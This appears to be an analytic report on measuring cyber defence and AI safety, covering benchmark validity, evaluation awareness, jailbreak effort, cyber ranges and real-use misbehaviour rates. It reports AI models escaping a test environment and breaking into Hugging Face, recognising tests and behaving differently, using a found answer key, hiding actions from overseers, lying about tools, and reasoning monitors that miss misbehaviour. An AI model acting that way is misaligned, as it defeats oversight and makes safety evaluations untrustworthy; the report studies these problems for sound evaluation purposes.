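Only the second row clearly improved. The longer detection time is less worrying than it looks, because Mandiant (2026) attributes it largely to intruders who had stayed hidden for a long time. Finding an intruder after a year raises the median, even though the victim is better off for having found them, and intruders who remain hidden don't affect it. But 14 days is still slow compared with some attacks. The time criminals typically took to pass their access to a network to another gang fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

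The fall from 52% to 50% may reflect a change in the sample. The Cyentia Institute's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025) covered 1.3 million applications, and the 2026 edition covered 1.6 million. If 1.3 million of those still had a rate of 52%, a rate of about 41% among the other 300,000 would produce the drop.

The patching figures are more worrying, though organisations may be working as hard as ever. The median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to patch than a year earlier. If it patched 38% of 100 flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next, it fixed about the same number (38, then 39), but the number left open rose from 62 to 111. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes this combination of more reported flaws and stagnant patching.

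Slow patching also changes how to interpret the rise in breaches that begin with exploited flaws. These flaws started 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). On its own, this matches Healey and Jain's prediction that attackers will have to hack their way in instead of logging in. But their companion prediction, that users will patch quickly, failed. Verizon's researchers blame the shift more on slow patching than on AI, as CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports, so attackers were probably exploiting unpatched flaws rather than responding to better defences. The same evidence weakens the optimistic interpretation of zero-days, which requires old flaws to become less useful.

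Averaging the six rows into one score would hide these connections. A single score is also hard to compare with earlier ones if its scale has changed. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, put the state of cyber conflict at 95 degrees Celsius in *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), but it had also reassessed the scale that year.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

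The 2026 editions cover 2025, so their data predate the latest AI models. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, July 2026) gathers more recent evidence. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into eight working attacks within a few hours, for well under $20,000. Researchers have also documented the first ransomware infection in which an AI model ran the whole extortion.

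Both findings count against threat predictions. Healey and Jain expect that if defenders are gaining, attackers' costs will rise and criminal gangs will struggle to recruit skilled people. But AI appears to make attacks cheaper to write, and a gang that can hand the work to a model needs fewer skilled people.

There is less evidence on consequences. Healey quotes figures showing that intrusions into cloud systems have risen by 35% since 2025, and that several measures of the frequency and severity of cybercrime have roughly doubled. Those rises go against the prediction that incidents will become rarer and cheaper, but they cover cybercrime in general, so AI may not be the cause. Leiserson's testimony to Congress, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), illustrates the problem with three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage. Such cases can show what attackers can do, but not how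 often they do it.

Healey predicts years in which AI uncovers flaws faster than defenders can fix them, much like the period from 1999 to 2004, when self-spreading programs caused more than $250 billion in losses. Defenders might gain the advantage once they have fixed or replaced the old software. This forecast describes the shape of the curve in advance, as Healey's third step requires. But he gives no date for the recovery, so any number of bad years would be consistent with his forecast. To be testable, the forecast would need a year by which breaches through known flaws should peak.

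Healey writes that organisations take 243 days on average to patch vulnerabilities, but this figure also needs care. It matches Veracode's half-life, the time developers take to fix half of the flaws that scans find in their applications. Verizon's median of 43 days is for a different task, installing fixes for flaws that attackers already exploit.

Other forecasts differ on where the curve will go. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also expects AI to help attackers first and defenders later. It describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which used AI agents to help detect the intrusion almost instantly. *Deception and Detection* (2026), an article in *International Security*, argues that AI favours defence over offence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict*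 (2025) collects nine arguments for each side. Because there are plausible arguments for both, predictions about particular indicators, with dates attached, would be more useful than another general forecast.

### Proposals for a national statistics office

Healey wants Congress to create a Bureau of Cyber Statistics to collect and analyse the data. He estimates that his proposed measurements might cost several million dollars. Scott would instead expand an existing body, the Office of Homeland Security Statistics, and have it combine incident reports from the many federal and state schemes that already require them. His model is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which combines the prices of hundreds of goods and services into a single inflation figure.

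Enlarging an existing office would probably be quicker. But that office is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which also contains CISA, so it would be reporting on the results of its own department's programmes. A separate bureau would be more independent but would need a new law.

Either body could keep definitions fixed, survey the small firms that vendors rarely see, and make loss estimates more consistent. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights in 2024, one insurance firm estimated that the airlines it studied lost $860 million, while Delta alone reported losing at least $500 million. Scott wants companies to explain how they calculated such figures.

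Healey and Jain suggest that the US government publish the number of "significant cyber incidents" it declares each year, which would not require a new office. The number would depend on officials' judgement and would be too small to reveal modest changes, but the government could use its existing records to set a baseline from past years.

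## Using AI safety benchmarks to track progress

AI developers can give every new model the same test, which nobody can do for national cyber defence. Researchers compare AI models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Companies publish safety benchmark scores with most major releases, and the scores tend to rise.

A model may score higher on a safety benchmark because it is safer, because it is better at tests in general, because its developers prepared it for that benchmark, or because it recognised the test and changed its behaviour in response. These possibilities bear on the benchmark's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the property its designers say it measures.

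### How closely safety scores follow ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability. The title is their term for presenting gains in ability as progress on safety.

The study started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, in subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. It rescaled each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate the rest.

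Next they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across the models. Models that do well on one ability test tend to do well on the others, so this single sum captured 71% of the variation. They used it as each model's capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Finally they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and compared the two rankings. They used the Spearman correlation, which without ties is

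1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared gaps add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8, or 80%.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
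| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

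For comparison, maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two US university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. ETHICS scores therefore track general ability about as closely as the two exams' maths scores track each other. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model knows what is right, but they flattered users more on the sycophancy benchmark, which tests how a model behaves. A developer who published only the ETHICS score could have reported progress while the model's behaviour got worse.

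Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low, and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks follow ability closely. Benchmarks near 40% are hard to classify. Even with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0 to 70%, and models from the same family are not independent. The result for ETHICS is much more certain, with a range of roughly 64% to 92%.

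"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concludes that weapons benchmarks such as WMDP are not prone to safetywashing, because more able models do worse on them. That is true, but a developer could still improve its WMDP score by releasing a weaker model. A benchmark with a strong negative correlation with ability is as closely related to ability as one with a strong positive correlation.

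The scoring rule alone can determine whether a benchmark tracks ability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where it claims 70% confidence. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The gap is zero for both models, but the other term is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that keeps only the gap.

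### Newer models and agents

The models in that study are now several generations old, so its correlations may not hold for current ones. Developers can also break the correlation between a safety score and ability by working on the problem the benchmark measures. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied similar checks to agents, models that act through software tools. It ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured ability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA.

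In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is

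2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 real models with valid results scored lower than this program, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The correlation with ability, as measured by MMLU, also depended on the score used. It was 0.76 for F1 but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives models harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least able of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, scored highest, with 0.89 out of 1. It may have refused more often than the others or been worse at carrying out the tasks. On R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe, the worst result of the 18.

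Wang and colleagues also show that a correlation based on only a few models can easily mislead. Among their first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to recognise fewer of R-Judge's safe records, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

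The correlation with capability also changed in tests of whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to behave worse among the first 21 tested (−0.44), but the correlation was weaker among 40 (−0.16), and the difference could be due to chance. A published correlation with capability therefore applies only to the models used to calculate it, and a developer should recalculate it for each new generation.

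### Whether gains from ability should count

If a model repeats fewer falsehoods, its users benefit whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger training run. On this view, it doesn't matter that TruthfulQA scores rise with models' general ability, because the models have still become more truthful.

Ren and colleagues reply that greater ability improves some properties while making others worse. A model that gives more accurate answers may also know more about weapons, so overall risk can rise along with the truthfulness score. They add that safety researchers should work on problems that will remain as models get larger.

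The reply is strongest on the question of credit, which depends, as for any security programme, on what would have happened without the work. Suppose a new model scores 80 on a truthfulness benchmark, up from 70 for the old one, and models of similar ability typically score 79. Users benefit from all ten points, but the developer can credit only about one to its safety work.

This calculation can also give safety work too little credit. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, in which case some of the 79 points are due to that training. Ren and colleagues have evidence that this was not the main explanation for TruthfulQA. They also tested base models, which have not gone through the training that turns them into chat assistants, and the correlation with ability was still 69.7%.

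Some researchers try to avoid the problem by comparing safety techniques only on the same underlying model. That works within a study, but Ren and colleagues observe that companies ignore such conventions when they advertise. For example, Google DeepMind presented results on one part of BBQ, a social bias benchmark, as evidence of safety. BBQ's designers had included that part as an ordinary question-answering test for comparison, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with ability.

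### What the tests leave out

A benchmark that is independent of ability can still be a poor measure of safety. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, covering general ability as well as safety. Roughly half tested an abstract quality such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear, agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, and 38% reused material from existing benchmarks or exams, which models may have memorised during training.

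Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. Of these, 81% tested only for known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts for bypassing a model's safeguards. Another 33 tested for new forms of risks that researchers already expected, and only two tested for risks that nobody had foreseen. The researchers caution that they coded the benchmarks manually, so their counts show general trends rather than exact shares.

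Before the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had used a message board to find one another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company drew on that incident to design a test of whether a model follows improper instructions on a message board. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed them in 52% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, followed them in none. The test can show whether this behaviour returns, but it could not have warned anyone before the attack because it was designed afterwards.

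Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, which give a rude joke the same weight as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished degrees of harm, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for their scale. Most of the benchmarks (68%) test a single exchange, so they would miss a harm that builds up over a long conversation.

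### Weighting failures by how often people ask

A failure rate on a benchmark also leaves out exposure, because it doesn't show how often users make the kind of request on which the model fails. Yu and colleagues propose adjusting for this:

adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category.

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model's refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and each category's share of real requests comes from WildChat, a collection of over a million real requests to chatbots. The model refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts, and self-harm made up 0.05% of real requests, so the adjusted frequency is 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or 11 harmful answers per million requests. For hate and toxicity, it is 0.049 × 0.0014, or about 69 per million.

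| Category | Failures on the benchmark | Real requests per million | Adjusted failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 7,900 | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 59,300 | 11,504 |

The rows for violence and sexual content use the detailed results in Yu and colleagues' appendix. Their main text gives each category the other's refusal rate and adjusted frequency, which makes violence look like the most common failure.

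On the benchmark, the model failed about 1.3 times as often on sexual content as on violence. After the adjustment, the ratio was nearly 10. The adjusted figures would be more useful to a company deciding where better safeguards would prevent the most bad answers.

The adjustment rests on several assumptions. WildChat users may not be typical, and a model may fail less often on ordinary requests than on prompts that researchers wrote to be difficult. The published self-harm results are all consistent with a set of 90 prompts, so 2.2% probably means two failures. With so few prompts, sampling error alone means the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 8%, and the adjusted frequency between 1 and 39 per million.

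Frequency also doesn't measure severity. One bad answer about self-harm could lead to a death, so 11 such answers may matter more than thousands of unwanted sexual passages. Yu and colleagues try to include severity in a copyright example. They take a failure rate of 0.6%, assume that 1% of requests are relevant attempts to get around the safeguards and that 0.2% of failures lead to legal action, and use a typical award of $31,591. For a platform with 3.65 million requests a year, multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year in expected awards, which they round to the order of $10,000.

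This figure is probably too low because it comes from averaging the awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives something close to the median. Court awards are heavy-tailed. If they roughly follow a log-normal distribution, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher and the expected cost is nearer $180,000.

The number of people using each model can also dominate a comparison between models. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to US teenagers in scenarios involving suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, yet the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as high, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A health official deciding which company to contact first needs the harm estimate weighted by usage, but it does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is 14 times as dangerous to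 talk to.

### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, showed how this assumption can fail. They trained models to avoid covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people overseeing it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that covert actions became rarer in tests after the training, but the models also became more aware that they might be in a test.

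The researchers then altered the models' reasoning directly. Covert actions rose substantially when they suppressed thoughts about being tested and fell when they added such thoughts. Awareness of the test therefore caused at least part of the improvement.

Suppose covert actions fall from 20% of test runs to 2% after training, but rise to 8% when researchers suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. If that awareness made little difference before training, about 12 of the 18 percentage points are a real improvement and the other six are due to the model recognising the test. The rate in real use may still differ from 8%, because real use is unlike a laboratory test in many other ways.

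Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under realistic ones. In one example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the safety limit is 10%, so the model appears to pass. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, the true rate is 25%, well over the limit. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely.

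Current models are good at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

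Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and act on it. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs of test recognition, as Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, and found them in 26% of the problems from a popular programming benchmark but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests is significant and "not always verbalized". Counts based on a model's written reasoning are therefore probably too low.

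*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that test awareness makes benchmark scores optimistic upper bounds on how safely a model will act. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, provides some evidence for this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it voiced suspicion of a test and in 39% of those where it did not. But suspicion may be more common in episodes with an obvious hazard, where the model would have been careful anyway. The effect on the overall score would also be modest if suspicion were rare. If a model with these two rates voiced suspicion in 19% of episodes, it would act unsafely in 36% overall, only three points below 39%. *SayDo* found no sign of test awareness in Claude Fable 5.2, but had only summaries of that model's reasoning.

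Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may decide that its actions have no real consequences. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. The model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this influenced its behaviour. Such a test could therefore understate a model's safety, so its score cannot be treated as an upper bound in every case.

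### Judging the improvement in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's results show how hard it has become to interpret a rising safety score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked systems outside its task in 55.4% of runs on a test built to tempt it, while Astra never did. But Apollo Research found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

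Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated the Hugging Face incident, as saying that a drop from a high rate to almost zero suggests OpenAI patched specific behaviours without fixing their underlying cause. OpenAI's best evidence against this comes from two tests it wrote after Astra's training had ended. In one, the share of runs in which the model tried to get around a warning fell from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 19% for Astra. Astra could not have trained on that exact test, but it might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than it normally would.

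OpenAI also ran a more realistic comparison, using 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents. Both models redid the final step of each task, with another AI model simulating the software tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. Astra's output referred to being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the tasks where neither model's output did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

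This is better evidence than the tests that tempted the models, because the tasks were real and voiced awareness cannot explain the difference. But the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, because it relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor was less than half as likely to catch Astra's serious misbehaviour as Sol's, the two models could have misbehaved about equally often.

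### Checks to make before relying on a score

Comparing models of similar ability helps rule out ability as the reason for a higher safety score. In Wang and colleagues' data, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B had almost identical GPQA scores, 33.3% and 33.2%, but scored 0.81 and 0.24 on AgentHarm. General knowledge cannot explain a gap that large, although the models may still differ in how well they use tools. A developer can make a cleaner comparison by training two copies of one model, one with a safety technique and one without, and testing both for safety and ability.

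The test items should be new to every model in the comparison. This prevents models from scoring well by memorising answers, and it also avoids the bias of building a test from an older model's failures. Suppose two models are equally safe and each fails on its own random 10% of prompts. If the developer keeps only the prompts that the old model failed, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on 10%, which looks like a 90% improvement. OpenAI warns of this effect in its own results, since it designed some of its jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models. For half of the prompts, it used an attacking system that had not been used to generate Astra's training data. That makes Astra's score more trustworthy but doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

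Benchmarks also need new items because old ones become too easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a benchmark no longer distinguishes well between models once many of them score near the top. On one OpenAI test of whether users can override a model's higher-priority instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks, so Astra's successor can improve on that score by at most 0.01 percentage points.

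Every score should come with a margin of error, because small counts of failures are as unreliable as small counts of incidents. Two equally safe models, each tested on 500 prompts, would show a gap as wide as 10 failures against 5 about 30% of the time. The margin should also reflect differences between repeated runs and between the automated judges that grade the answers. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each safety score with a measure of how easily models can recognise the benchmark as a test.

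The most demanding check is whether a benchmark predicts behaviour in real use. A developer could rank its last several models by benchmark score, and again by how often each one did something seriously harmful per million tasks for users. With four models, the two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in 24, so even a perfect match would be only moderately good evidence. If the rankings disagree, the developer should trust the rate in real use, provided its monitoring catches a similar share of each model's misbehaviour.

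## Measuring AI safety from attacks, real use and incidents

Three kinds of evidence are more closely tied to harm than a benchmark score is: the effort experts need to defeat a model's safeguards, the model's behaviour in real use, and the incidents that come to light.

| Source | What is counted | Denominator | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert attacks | Hours or money spent before the safeguards fail | One model and one type of harmful request | Results depend on the attackers' skill and budget |
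| Real use | Replies or actions that a grader flags | Sampled replies or tasks | The grader makes mistakes, and samples leave out some users |
| Incidents | Harmful events that reach the press or a regulator | Usually none | Many events reach neither |

Among these measures, only incidents are outcomes. Safeguard strength is an intermediate measure, because stronger safeguards reduce harm only if somebody would otherwise have misused the model. Failure rates in real use fall between the two, because a dangerous answer is an actual failure but the user may do nothing with it.

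### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some also run separate programs that block dangerous answers. Specialists at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attack these safeguards to test how well they work. The most serious failure is a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes universal jailbreaks for every system the specialists had tested.

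On a pass-or-fail scale, every system would therefore score zero, which would hide any progress. Measuring the effort needed to break them shows large differences. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. The extra hours discourage less determined attackers and give the company more time to notice an attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts.

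The 40-fold difference is uncertain because each figure seems to describe a single successful attack, and finding a flaw depends partly on luck. If search times follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, the times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. AISI also chose the pair from one of the best-defended areas. But the attacks themselves suggest a real improvement, because the first used a publicly known weakness and the second system required a new attack.

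The improvement was also uneven. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described "huge strides" but acknowledged that protection varied across companies. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed to break one model's safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company that published only the first figure would make its safeguards against those other requests look 30 times as strong as they are.

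Unlike scores on many safety benchmarks, a model's resistance to attack doesn't simply follow its ability. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how often attacks on them succeeded, the test scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in attack success. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences, which is what a measure of safety work should reflect.

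Effort can also be measured in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower limit, and the true cost could be $15,000 or $1 million. Averaging it with the other models' costs as if it were the actual cost would understate how well the strongest safeguards held.

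Cost is becoming a better measure than expert time because attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such an attack may take little expert time but a lot of computing power.

Attackers also improve, so testers should attack an old model again whenever they test a new one. Suppose a model took seven hours to break in 2025, and its successor also takes seven hours in 2026. If experts with the 2026 tools can break the old model in two hours, the new model takes the same attackers 3.5 times as long to break. Comparing only the two seven-hour results would miss that improvement.

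### What a model can do once the safeguards fail

The value of seven hours' protection depends on what the attacker gains at the end. AISI examines this partly with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

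AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. They spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

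| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Pass-or-fail scoring is a poor measure here too. Both newer models succeeded in every completed run, so their success rates don't distinguish them, but the cost per success fell by 61% from one to the next. Their reliability also remains somewhat uncertain, because 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%.

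Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. One of Windows' main password protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. On the other hand, AISI did not test how much more a model could achieve with a bigger budget or a skilled person guiding it.

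Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

The same models were less successful in other tests. In September the testing company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The difficulty labels may not reflect how hard the challenges were for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 14% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones.

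AISI has also revised its estimate of how fast AI cyber capability is growing. It measures cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and tracks the length of the longest ones that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first estimate implies tasks 2.8 times as long and the second 5.9 times. Safeguards that seemed to be improving fast enough under the first estimate might therefore be improving too slowly.

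A simple calculation of an attacker's cost per target combines safeguard strength with model ability. Suppose an expert's time costs $200 an hour and, once the safeguards are broken, each attack on a company costs $168. Breaking the safeguards costs about $33 if it takes 10 minutes and $1,400 if it takes seven hours. A universal jailbreak can be reused, so if the attacker uses it on 100 targets, the stronger safeguards raise the total cost per target from $168 to only $182, or 8%. If the developer detects and blocks the jailbreak after five targets, the stronger safeguards raise the cost per target from $175 to $448. The time a developer takes to block a jailbreak can therefore matter as much as the time an expert takes to find it.

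Attackers can also choose a different model. Anyone who downloads an *open-weight* model, whose internal parameters are public, can remove its trained refusals with little effort and switch off any separate monitoring. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Once they do, the effort needed to misuse those abilities will drop sharply, however strong OpenAI's safeguards are. Strong safeguards on the leading models can provide a delay, which AISI calls an adaptation buffer, during which defenders can prepare.

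### How often models misbehave in real use

Developers can measure a model's misbehaviour in real use by having another AI model grade a random sample of conversations. OpenAI has published unusually detailed results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), which analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A version of GPT-5 checked the model's last reply in each sampled conversation for 20 kinds of behaviour. The table shows five of them.

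| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rates don't all move in the same direction. The rate of flagged help with non-violent wrongdoing fell with each new model, while the rate of flagged sexual content ended well above where it began. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 13 of the 20 rates rose and seven fell, though some changes were tiny. One of the largest changes was in replies where the model lied about its tools, which rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000.

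The smallest rates are based on few cases. At 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 26 flagged for self-harm. Because of chance variation, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000, so the fall from 5.0 may not be real.

The sample also covers only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts, file attachments and outside developers' applications. Someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, in which case the true rates of wrongdoing would be higher.

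A change between two models may also have little to do with the models. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI had also changed the models' standing instructions during that time. A comparison of two single weeks could therefore show a rise or a fall, depending on the weeks chosen.

Even so, these rates make it possible to check whether benchmark scores predict behaviour in real use, which is the most important test of a benchmark. OpenAI's usual benchmark of difficult prompts predicted it poorly. In 13 cases where a real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the benchmark moved in the same direction in only seven, about what would be expected by chance. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, for example, failures on the benchmark's sexual content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but the rate in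 real use rose by two-thirds.

Replaying ordinary conversations worked better. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement, which a grader checks. This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the same 13 cases, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

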